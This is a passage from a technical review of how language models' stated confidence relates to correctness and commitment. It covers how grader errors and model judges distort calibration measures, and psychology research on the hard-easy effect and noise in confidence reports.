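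The pattern held when Kumaran removed the cautious wording, although GPT-4o then abstained on 35% of the SimpleQA questions instead of 72%. It also held for four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B in its thinking mode) on four benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Stated confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 comparisons, by a median of 0.16. For GPT-oss-120B on MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.77 for correctness and 0.96 for commitment.

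A difference like this can arise even if stated confidence carries information only about correctness. In the running example, error-free reports predict correctness with an AUROC of about 0.73. If the model committed to every answer above a fixed confidence level, the same reports would predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The difference would be about 0.27, as large as any in the table. Kumaran makes the same general point and therefore relies on a further analysis.

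The prompts may also contribute. The rating and decision prompts both begin with the question and the model's earlier answer, whereas token probability comes from when the model first answered. If this shared opening has an effect, it would apply to both the rating and the decision.

### A noisy readout or two signals?

The further analysis compares the two accounts introduced earlier. In the noisy-readout account,

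report = truth signal + noise

and in the two-signal account,

report = truth signal + commitment component

where the commitment component is unrelated to correctness. In both accounts, the model abstains when this sum falls below a threshold.

To decide between them, Kumaran used regression to remove what the reports shared with token probability, the stand-in for the truth signal. If the remainder was pure noise, Kumaran expected it to predict nothing. The remainder predicted commitment in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.77. For correctness, its AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, with a median close to chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is better understood as readiness to commit than as a noisy estimate of correctness.

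However, the two accounts as written make the same prediction. Both add a term unrelated to correctness to the truth signal and apply the threshold to the sum. Noise that lifts a report above the threshold also turns the decision into a commitment, so the remainder would predict commitment even if it were pure noise.

The accounts differ only if the noise arises while the model writes its rating and is gone by the time it decides. The experiment gives evidence against such short-lived noise. The decision prompt did not contain the rating, so a chance error in writing the number could not have influenced the decision. These models also used greedy decoding, which makes such errors unlikely. Whatever makes up the remainder must persist from one prompt to the next.

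The persistent component could be readiness to commit or a mistaken but stable belief that the answer is right. Which one it is matters for understanding the model, but either one flattens the regression slope if it is unrelated to correctness. Taken literally, the two-signal account therefore does not describe differential error.

Another objection is that token probability is an imperfect measure of the information about correctness. Whatever it misses stays in the remainder and may explain why the remainder predicts commitment. Kumaran replies that token probability only has to capture most of the information about correctness that it shares with stated confidence. If the remainder still held such information, it should predict correctness better than chance, but it didn't in the median comparison.

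The paper also controls for whether the answer was correct and, on SimpleQA, for the difficulty of the question, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right in 20 runs. Controlling for difficulty hardly changed the results, but the share of predictive power that remained varied widely between models. On SimpleQA, after controlling for correctness and token probability, Gemma 4's stated confidence kept 92% of its power to predict commitment, while GPT-4o's kept 17%.

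The reply is convincing about information that corresponds to actual correctness. It can't rule out an internal judgment about truth that happens to be wrong, since such a judgment wouldn't predict correctness either. It is also uncertain how good a stand-in token probability is. For GPT-4o on the four-option SimpleQA questions, Kumaran reports an AUROC of 0.74 for token probability, while the earlier study of abstention by Kumaran and colleagues reports 0.90.

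Some of the remainders had AUROCs for correctness as low as 0.40, so they tended to be higher on wrong answers. This pattern would be harmful differential error, and Kumaran treats it as evidence against the strongest version of the noisy-readout account.

The method can produce the reversal by itself when many reports are equal. Suppose a model reports 100 for two answers, and token probability is higher for the first. The regression predicts a higher report for the first answer, so that answer's remainder is lower. Among equal reports, then, the remainder falls as token probability rises. Since token probability is higher for right answers on average, the remainder will be higher on average for wrong ones.

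The most extreme case was Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro with a scale from 0 to 100, where nearly 99% of the reports were 100. Token probability had an AUROC of about 0.80 for correctness, and the remainder had 0.215, close to 1 minus that value. On SimpleQA with the same scale, the AUROCs were 0.66 for token probability and 0.36 for the remainder. Ties also lower the remainder's AUROC for commitment, so the link to commitment may be stronger than it looks, while the apparent reversal for correctness is unreliable.

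A rough calculation avoids ranking the remainders. If the part of the report that token probability doesn't explain is unrelated to correctness, the correlations multiply:

r(report, correctness) = r(report, token probability) × r(token probability, correctness)

The normal-distribution formula for AUROC converts the published AUROCs for token probability into correlations, then converts the products back into predicted AUROCs for stated confidence. On SimpleQA, the predicted and observed AUROCs both range from 0.53 to 0.59. On MMLU-Pro, the observed AUROCs are higher than predicted, ranging from 0.62 to 0.65 rather than 0.56 to 0.59.

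If the error in stated confidence, relative to token probability, were differential in a way that hurt prediction, the observed values would be below the predicted ones, but none is more than 0.01 below. The SimpleQA results are about what error unrelated to correctness would produce. On MMLU-Pro, stated confidence seems to contain some information about correctness that token probability lacks.

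The unrelated component may be very large. Token probability explained only 2% to 16% of the variance in stated confidence across the eight comparisons. Reliability, the share of variance that is related to truth, is probably higher than this because token probability is an imperfect measure of the truth signal. Even so, greedy decoding had almost eliminated the decoding noise that repeated reports would reveal, so the unexplained variance is far larger than that noise.

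### Internal signals of commitment and correctness

Kumaran also looked for the two signals inside Gemma 4, using its activations on SimpleQA questions just after the answer and before any mention of the decision. A linear probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. In Gemma 3, the figures were 0.95 and 0.64. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, Gemma 4's activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.68, so most of this signal forms later.

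The correctness probe's weak performance matters more for attenuation. In Gemma 4, the probe did about as well as a combination of stated confidence on both scales and token probability, so the activations seem to contain little further information about errors that a linear probe could extract. This may be specific to these questions, since Cacioli's probes on a much smaller Gemma model reached 0.837 on trivia.

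The directions that best predicted commitment and correctness in Gemma 4 were almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.01. This is consistent with separate signals but is weak evidence for them, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. The decision to abstain was also only weakly related to correctness, since Gemma 4 abstained on 14% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones.

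To test whether the signal behind stated confidence influences Gemma 4's decision, Kumaran added a vector to the model's activations as it decided. This vector was the difference between the average activations on 100 answers with high stated confidence and on 100 with low stated confidence, minus the part it shared with a similar vector for token probability.

Pushing the model towards low confidence made it abstain more often on 200 test questions. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because abstention was already rare. The direction specific to token probability also changed abstention, so the decision to abstain depends on more than one signal. Kumaran did not repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate.

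The intervention shows that activity associated with stated confidence can cause the model to commit to an answer or abstain. That activity could still be related to truth, because strengthening a belief that the answer is right should also make the model commit more often. The intervention also doesn't measure whether the activity is stronger on wrong answers, which differential error requires.

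### Where reports do identify errors

The earlier abstention study gives the best evidence that confidence signals guide behavior. Kumaran and colleagues let GPT-4o abstain on SimpleQA questions. It abstained on 57% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything.

They then steered Gemma 3's activations along a direction derived from token probabilities. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. In a mediation analysis, changes in confidence accounted for about two thirds of this effect, and changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision accounted for a quarter. In all four models they analysed, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after they controlled for token probability and question difficulty.

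These results are hard to reconcile with the view that stated confidence is just a habit of speech, but they also show that a signal can strongly influence which questions a model answers while barely separating right answers from wrong ones. When pushed hardest towards low confidence, Gemma 3 answered only a third of the questions and got 59% of those right. When pushed hardest towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 54% of those right.

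The trivia results of Meyer and colleagues are stronger counterevidence. Stated confidence had AUROCs near 0.95, which would be impossible if wrong answers regularly received as much confidence as right ones.

This holds even for the mistakes that the models repeated unanimously. DeepSeek Flash's AUROC of 0.956 means that, on average, its wrong answers outranked 4.4% of the right ones. Even if DeepSeek's four repeated mistakes accounted for all of the misranking, they would have outranked only about 10% of the right answers on average. Under the same assumption, Claude's two repeated mistakes would have outranked 25%. A misconception can therefore recur in every answer and still come with lower stated confidence.

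The same study includes a small test on longer text. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each. Confidence averaged 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for those it contradicted, and the AUROC was 0.884. Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, and one of them had a confidence of at least 0.90.

Using the same weights to answer and to rate also doesn't force a model to rate its own answer highest. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's test, Qwen3-8B's most likely answer was also its highest-rated one on only 592 of 1,000 questions. Because the two can differ, the rating may help detect a wrong answer.

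The questions probably explain part of the contrast between an AUROC near 0.95 and one near 0.56. Kumaran's version of SimpleQA includes a wrong option chosen to resemble the right one, and the models chose that option in 76% to 84% of their errors. These near misses should be harder to recognize than ordinary trivia mistakes. A model that guesses among four options is also right a quarter of the time, so some right answers are guesses that should get low confidence, which lowers the AUROC even if the reports are honest.

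Easy questions alone don't guarantee useful reports. Kimi K2 Think got 83% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was only 0.58. The trivia study and Kumaran also tested different models, and no study has compared both groups on the same questions.

An AUROC below 0.5 would clearly indicate harmful error, since classical noise can't produce it. None of Kumaran's 24 comparisons using the ten verbal classes and the standard prompt fell below 0.5. But GPT-4o, which was in those comparisons, showed a negative correlation in the study of authors' ages. Unless that correlation is a sampling accident, a favorable result for a model on one task doesn't rule out harmful error on another.

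## What happens when correctness is also measured with error?

Whether a model appears more confident on its wrong answers depends partly on how its answers are graded. A string-matching program, a second language model or a person grades each answer against a reference, and all three make mistakes. These mistakes bias the estimated slope of correctness on stated confidence, unlike random noise in a continuous outcome.

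### Why grading errors don't cancel

When the outcome is a continuous quantity such as temperature, noise in measuring it doesn't bias the slope. A noisy thermometer reads too high about as often as too low, on both hot and cold days, so the average reading at each value of the predictor stays correct.

A grader can err only by marking a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so grading errors pull the average grades of right and wrong answers closer together. *Misclassification In Binary Choice Models* notes that error in a right-or-wrong outcome is necessarily non-classical and biases even a linear regression.

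Let f0 be the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and f1 the share of wrong answers that it marks right. Right answers then receive an average grade of 1 − f0 instead of 1, and wrong answers receive f1 instead of 0. If neither share depends on stated confidence, the slope shrinks in the same proportion as the distance between the two averages:

slope with graded answers = (1 − f0 − f1) × slope with true correctness

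Suppose a grader fails 5% of right answers and never passes a wrong one, so that f0 = 0.05, f1 = 0 and the factor is 0.95. In the running example, noise in the reports has already lowered the slope from 1 to 0.69. These grading errors lower it to 0.66, and the correlation falls from 0.29 to 0.26.

Logistic regression is more sensitive to grading errors. With the same grader, an answer that has a 99% chance of being right has a 94% chance of being marked right, which lowers its log-odds from 4.6 to 2.8. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the log-odds fall from 0.4 to 0.3. The gap between the two answers therefore shrinks by 41% in log-odds, compared with 5% in probability. Even with an f0 of 0.02, the gap in log-odds would shrink by 25%. Hausman reports simulations in which misclassifying as few as 2% of outcomes caused significant bias in models of this kind.

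### Confident right answers marked wrong

Strict grading lowers measured accuracy most where a model is most confident, because the share of right answers is highest there. In the running example, 89% of the answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right, but the strict grader marks 84% of these answers right. This makes the model look overconfident by 11 percentage points at that level instead of 6. More than a quarter of the answers the grader marks wrong there are actually right, compared with 7% at a stated confidence of 0.55.

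The problem gets worse as models improve. If a model states a confidence of 0.98 and is right 98% of the time, the same grader marks 7% of those answers wrong, and about 70% of the answers marked wrong are right. Meyer and colleagues point out that a confident right answer that is marked wrong looks exactly like the overconfidence researchers are trying to study.

They found several such answers in their own trivia data. They first graded the answers by matching them against the dataset's references, then manually checked every answer marked wrong. The matching had treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. One reference answer listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct.

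The check reversed four grades for DeepSeek Flash and three for Claude Sonnet 5, and removed a disputed question about the origin of French fries. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 and Claude's from 0.88 to 0.919. The four reversals alone reduced DeepSeek's apparent overconfidence by about 4 percentage points, more than the calibration error that remained (0.029).

Automatic grading did much worse on the biographical claims. Claude Sonnet 5 compared DeepSeek's claims with Wikipedia and labeled 20 of them "contradicted". Meyer's group checked these 20 by hand and changed 15 to "supported" or "insufficient evidence".

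Both checks covered only answers that the grader had rejected, so they could find correct answers marked wrong but not wrong answers marked correct. They imply an f0 of 0.03 to 0.04 for the trivia answers and leave f1 unknown, so the corrected accuracies could be slightly too high.

Ghosh and colleagues instead sampled 200 grades, about 50 from each of their four automatic graders, and a human check agreed with 195. In the other five, one grader, which compares formulas symbolically, had marked right maths answers wrong because of their formatting. The overall agreement of 97.5% met the study's 95% requirement, but that grader agreed with the human check only 90% of the time. Its f0 must have been at least about 10%, since it can wrongly fail only right answers. Researchers who used these grades to compare self-assessment on maths and trivia could mistake the formatting problem for a difference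 in the model.

Error rates can be much larger. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people grade 141 answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a small Qwen model. Exact matching had marked 48 of the 115 right answers as wrong and none of the 26 wrong answers as right. If those errors were unrelated to confidence, they would multiply the slope by 0.58.

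Feng's group also tested what happens when a developer relies on exact-match grades. For each model and dataset, they used these grades to choose between raw stated confidence and several alternatives, most of them recalibrated versions of it. The chosen versions had a Brier score 0.239 better than raw confidence when judged by the exact-match grades, but 0.103 worse when judged by the human grades.

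For example, one right answer had a raw confidence of 1.00 and a recalibrated confidence of 0.72, so the squared errors should have been 0 and 0.08. Exact matching marked the answer wrong, which changed the errors to 1 and 0.52 and made the recalibrated confidence look better. With a cutoff of 0.8, the chosen versions accepted 57 fewer right answers per 100 than raw confidence did, while rejecting only 8 more wrong ones. On a second set of questions, the loss in Brier score was only 0.017 and the confidence interval included zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

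### Strict and lenient errors affect different measures

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derived what grading errors do to AUROC if they are unrelated to the confidence signal. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share marked wrong that really are wrong. Their result simplifies to

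AUROC_observed = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (AUROC_true − 0.5)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the grader misgrades 2% of all its answers.

| Type of error | f0 | f1 | Slope multiplied by | AUROC's distance from 0.5 multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers marked wrong | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Wrong answers marked right | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The same number of grading errors can barely affect one measure and seriously distort the other. Because wrong answers are scarce, a few right answers marked wrong make up a large part of the group marked wrong, which lowers AUROC. Marking the same number of wrong answers as right removes a fifth of the real errors, which shrinks every difference in accuracy between confidence levels by a fifth.

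The four DeepSeek answers that matching misgraded would therefore have reduced the slope by only 4%. If their stated confidence was typical of right answers, they would have reduced AUROC from 0.956 to about 0.82.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula, in which flipping each grade with probability p multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2p. The two formulas agree when half the answers are right. For a model that is right 90% of the time, flipping 5% of the grades removes about a third of the distance, while the simpler formula gives a tenth. Under either formula, independent errors shrink the distance by the same factor for every confidence signal, so they don't change which signal ranks first unless the sample is small.

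### How reliable are model judges?

Many studies now grade answers with a language model instead of string matching because a model can recognize a paraphrase. These graders make few mistakes when the reference answer is short and unambiguous. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 graded answers to maths questions with integer solutions, and its verdicts matched a rule-based program's in 99.31% of 70,431 cases. The program could extract an answer from only 74% of the runs, so the comparison leaves out the runs whose answers were hardest to extract.

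*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments of 400 short answers with those of two people. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was at least 0.93 for every pair of raters.

Feng and colleagues obtained much less favorable results, probably because they asked a different question. The two people in the Gemini check compared each answer with the reference, so high agreement means that the judge applied the reference correctly. Feng's annotators looked up the facts themselves. They estimated that about 30% of the answers labeled wrong in a dataset with reference-based labels were right, while only about 4% of those labeled right were wrong. If the reference is incomplete, a judge that applies it correctly can still reject right answers.

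The table shows the error rates from Feng's main test and from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), in which people checked a model judge's grades of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The last column assumes that the errors are unrelated to confidence.

| Grader | Answers | f0 | f1 | Slope multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | General knowledge | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Reference appears anywhere in the answer | General knowledge | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
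| Model judge with references | General knowledge | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Model judge with references and retrieved facts | General knowledge | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Model judge with references | Legal | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.82 |

Feng's group stratified their sample by the dataset's own labels, so it may contain more hard-to-grade answers than an ordinary benchmark run. Even so, a typical model judge could plausibly flatten the slope by a fifth, about as much as moderate noise in the confidence reports would.

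Some judges are more often too lenient than too strict. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, found errors by two judges on 5.0% and 6.2% of its questions. Among the errors that affected a right-or-wrong verdict, 64% of the first judge's were too strict and 77% of the second's were too lenient. Although the two judges have similar error rates, their errors would therefore distort the slope and AUROC in different ways.

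Judges are much less reliable without a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. It was 0.919 with a reference answer and 0.645 with neither a reference nor background knowledge. Balanced accuracy equals 1 − (f0 + f1)/2, so doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the factor that multiplies the slope, which is 0.84 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. The 0.919 is somewhat inflated because the right answers in the test repeated the reference.

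Random variation between runs seems to be a minor problem when the judge has a reference. In Feng's test, two runs of the same model judge differed by about 0.02 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports that 13.6% of repeated verdicts differed from the majority, but those judges were older, smaller models choosing between two good responses, which is harder to do consistently than deciding whether an answer matches a reference.

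### Grading errors that follow confidence

The slope formula fails if the grader's errors are related to stated confidence. In that case they add a term of their own:

slope with graded answers = slope with true correctness + Cov(X, grading error) / Var(X)

The grading error is the grade minus true correctness, so it is +1 for a wrong answer marked right. If a judge makes the same mistakes as the answering model, it will tend to mark wrong answers right when the model's stated confidence was high. The new term can then be positive, which makes the link between confidence and correctness look stronger than it is.

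For example, a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9, 45 of them right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.6, 24 of them right. A judge then marks ten of the wrong answers as correct.

| Grading | Marked right at 0.9 | Marked right at 0.6 | Slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 75% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Judge passes ten wrong answers at random | 83% | 73% | 0.34 | 0.57 |
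| Judge passes ten wrong answers stated with 0.9 | 92% | 60% | 1.06 | 0.73 |

In the last row, a badly overconfident model looks almost perfectly calibrated, and statistics computed from these grades alone would not reveal the problem.

Shared mistakes are common enough to make this a concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

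Kim's group then used one model as the judge, with its answers in place of the answer key. This inflated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because the judge marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. The study shows that shared errors affect grades, but it didn't measure confidence, so it doesn't show that they steepen the slope. That depends on whether the shared errors are the ones made with high confidence.

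A reference answer should prevent most of this. In the human check, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people about as well when judging its own answers as when judging GPT-4o's, so it showed no sign of favoring itself. But a judge doesn't always follow the reference. Lee et al. (2026) replaced reference answers with incorrect ones and found that judges' scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge model had learned. The same conflict arises with a correct reference when the judge shares the answering model's misconception.

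Hiding the stated confidence from the judge, as Meyer's group did for the biographical claims, keeps that number from swaying the judge's verdict. It doesn't prevent errors that come from misconceptions the judge shares with the model being judged.

Using several judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a signal's estimated performance varied with the choice of a single judge, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, and that averaging over four judges roughly halved this variation. These figures come from resampling a set of judges, so they leave out any error the judges all share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would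 be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The most accurate judges' errors were even more strongly correlated.

### Graders that react to length

A grader and a confidence signal can also be related because both depend on the length of the answer. Many studies have graded answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap between an answer and its reference, and have often counted an answer as right if it scored at least 0.5. If the reference is "Ljubljanica", the answer "The Ljubljanica" scores 0.67 and passes. "The river that runs through Ljubljana is the Ljubljanica" scores 0.2 and fails, although it is just as correct.

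The probability of a whole answer also falls with length. Long answers therefore score low on both the confidence measure and the correctness measure, which agree partly because both depend on length.

Santilli and colleagues found that the ranking of uncertainty measures depended on how answers were graded. They applied eight measures to answers from four models with about 7 billion parameters, on four question sets, and graded the answers with seven methods. They also had four people rate each of 450 answers. Answer length, in tokens or characters, was competitive with real uncertainty measures under several grading methods based on word overlap or text similarity. It came last when language models were the judges, and their grades agreed best with the human ratings.

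Researchers could benefit from this sensitivity, deliberately or not. Ielanskyi and colleagues calculated how often each measure would rank in the top three if its supporters could pick the most favorable grader. The share of cases rose from 12.5% to 50% for the probability of an answer's least likely token, and from 25% to 37.5% for P(True).

Santilli's group didn't test confidence stated as a number, and there is less reason to expect it to vary with answer length. They suggest that vocabulary or writing style might affect both stated confidence and a model judge's verdict, but they didn't measure this. The clearer risk is that grading by word overlap could make token probability look better than stated confidence merely because of answer length. This can't explain why token probability did better in Kumaran's experiments, where the models chose among fixed options and grading required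 no judgment about wording.

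## Why do models look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones?

Even when answers are graded correctly, language models' confidence tends to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the same tests. On 86 logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 86%, but it got 36% right. On 173 reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, its stated confidence averaged 79%, and it got 93% right.

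Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. They measure overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the effect in people in 1977. On two-choice general-knowledge questions, people were overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident when they got more right.

Since the 1990s, researchers have disagreed about whether the hard-easy effect occurs because people misjudge difficulty or because their reports contain random error. Michael and colleagues favor the noise explanation for language models. If they are right, the same noise causes the hard-easy effect and flattens the slope, so researchers could take the effect as a sign that the slope needs correcting.

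### The same reports can look too extreme or too cautious

In the running example, noise made the reports look too extreme, because answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 were right only 89% of the time. The hard-easy effect looks like the reverse, because accuracy varies a lot between hard and easy questions while confidence stays too close to the middle.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalyzed three studies in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* and showed that both patterns can come from the same data. Earlier researchers who grouped people's judgments by the objective probability of the event had found them too cautious, while those who grouped judgments by the stated probability had found them overconfident. Erev and colleagues then reproduced both results with a model in which people form correct judgments but report them with random error.

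In an invented example, a person answers 120 questions with two options each, so confidence runs from 0.5 (a guess) to 1. The chance of a right answer is 0.5 for 40 of the questions, 0.75 for another 40 and 1 for the rest. Half the time the person reports this chance exactly. Otherwise an error pushes the report one step up or down, unless it is already at the end of the scale.

| True chance | Reported 0.5 | Reported 0.75 | Reported 1.0 | Average report |
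|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0.94 |
| **Expected share right** | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.94 | |

The person has no bias, but reading across the rows makes them look overconfident by six percentage points on the hardest questions and underconfident by six on the easiest. Reading down the columns makes them look overconfident by six points when certain and underconfident by six when guessing.

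The column pattern is the usual effect of noise in a predictor, but the row pattern depends on the limits of the scale. If reports could go below 0.5, the errors on the hardest questions would cancel, and the average report on them would be 0.5. Classical noise alone therefore doesn't produce a hard-easy effect when the analyst groups questions by their true chance. But in most studies the analyst doesn't know the true chance and has to group questions by observed accuracy, which creates further problems.

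### Three artefacts

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, identified three ways the hard-easy effect can arise without any bias in how people process information.

**Scale ends.** Because the confidence scale has ends, an error in the report can only lower it when the person is sure to be right and can only raise it when the person is purely guessing, as in the table. To estimate the size of this effect, Juslin and colleagues fitted a noise model to almost 40,000 responses from their own laboratory. The best-fitting noise had a standard deviation of 0.14 (a variance of 0.02). With that much noise, a perfectly calibrated person would appear overconfident by 0.06 on a test with 50% accuracy and underconfident by 0.06 on one with 100% accuracy.

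When an analyst plots overconfidence against accuracy, accuracy appears on both axes. Suppose someone takes four equally difficult 20-question tests, with a 75% chance of answering each question correctly and 75% confidence in each answer.

| Test | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
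| 4 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 |

One lucky or unlucky answer per test is enough to produce a perfect hard-easy effect, with a slope of −1. The error here is all in the measured accuracy, since the stated confidence contains no noise.

Regression to the mean also produces this effect when confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated across topics. Suppose both average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and their correlation is 0.6. Topics with an accuracy of 0.60 are 0.15 below the mean, but confidence in them averages only 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 below it, at 0.66. This looks like overconfidence of six points on these topics, and underconfidence of six points on topics with an accuracy of 0.90.

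Juslin and colleagues distinguish two sources of the imperfect correlation between confidence and accuracy. If it comes from measurement error, longer tests will weaken the hard-easy effect. If the correlation is imperfect even in the long run, the effect will return in every replication. They consider this second case a more genuine hard-easy effect, although they doubt that "bias" is the right word for it.

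Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived a condition that covers all three artefacts. The slope of overconfidence on accuracy can be written as

hard-easy slope = Cov(confidence, accuracy) / Var(accuracy) − 1

The first term is the slope of confidence on accuracy. The hard-easy effect therefore appears whenever confidence rises by less than one point for each point of accuracy, whatever the reason. Even a judge who is perfectly calibrated on every question will show the effect across tests, because luck makes accuracy vary more than confidence. Merkle concludes that nearly all judges show it in realistic experiments, so finding it doesn't help researchers choose between explanations.

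Juslin and colleagues tried to remove two of the artefacts from 17 of their own data sets. To correct for the shared term, they split each set of questions in half, measured accuracy on one half and overconfidence on the other, and then swapped the halves.

| Correction | Slope of overconfidence on accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | −0.63 |
| Scale ends | −0.41 |
| Shared term | −0.42 |
| Both | −0.20 |

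They describe the remaining effect as modest, and it is not statistically significant. However, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 0.07, so a substantial effect is still possible. Accuracy on half the questions is also a noisy predictor of overconfidence on the other half, so some of the drop from −0.63 to −0.42 could be attenuation introduced by splitting the questions.

### Replies to the noise explanation

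The strongest reply is that average confidence minus overall accuracy is the same number whichever variable the analyst groups by. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) make this point in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, though they accept that a negative relationship between overconfidence and accuracy is to be expected on statistical grounds. In the invented example with 120 questions, both averages are 0.75, so the person is not overconfident overall. But when Brenner and colleagues had people predict strangers' answers to personal questions, average confidence was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%, a difference that noise averaging zero can't create.

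Noise near the end of a scale doesn't average to zero, so an analyst still has to work out how much overconfidence it could cause. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), two of whom had co-written the paper that started the debate, developed a method for this. They compared the confidence reports in a new study with what perfectly calibrated judgments plus random error would produce, and found clear overconfidence beyond what the error would cause.

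Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, added that researchers who called overconfidence a regression effect seemed to mean a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain. This fits the distinction in Brenner's reply. Regression can explain why overconfidence changes with difficulty, but not why people are too confident on average.

Some explanations of overconfidence involve no noise. McKenzie (1997), in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, simulated people who judge one answer without considering how plausible the other is. Someone judging each claim separately might find both "absinthe is a liqueur" and "absinthe is a precious stone" 80% plausible. If exactly one must be true, confidence in each should be 50%. In McKenzie's main simulation, ignoring the alternative raised average confidence from 69% to 75% and lowered expected accuracy from 69%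 to 63%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's example of the actor with two birth years has the same structure.

Another dispute is about the choice of questions. Researchers tend to pick questions with surprising answers, such as whether Rome or New York is further north, and people's usual reasoning fails on these more often than in daily life. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 data sets of selected questions with 35 of questions drawn at random from a defined domain, such as all countries. Average confidence was 73% in both groups. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence almost disappeared with random selection.

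Brenner and colleagues had already objected that random selection merely makes the questions easier. In five earlier data sets with randomly chosen questions and an accuracy of 65% or less, people were overconfident by seven percentage points on average. Juslin's group replied by comparing selected and random sets with equal accuracy. Among the harder sets, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 points for random ones, so selection seems to matter but doesn't explain all of the overconfidence.

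The same concern applies to language model benchmarks. A model that looks overconfident on questions with near-miss options, like those in Kumaran's version of SimpleQA, might be reasonably calibrated on the questions users ask.

### Guessing how long people live

A test of the noise explanation needs questions whose difficulty is known without error. Michael and colleagues created such a test, called LifeEval. In each question, they told the model a person's sex and the age the person had already reached, then asked it to guess the age at death and state its confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. One question was about an American man who had lived to at least 25, with an allowed error of 5 years.

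US life tables give the probability of dying at each age, so the researchers could calculate the chance that any guess would succeed. For a guess of k years and a permitted error of r years,

chance of success = Σ S(i) × q(i), summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here S(i) is the probability that a person of that sex who has reached the starting age will also reach age i, and q(i) is the probability that someone who has reached age i dies at that age. The researchers defined difficulty as 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is right. If the person is a man who has already reached 80 and the margin is 20 years, the best guess is very likely to be right. If the model knows only the person's sex and the margin is 1 year, even the best guess will probably be wrong.

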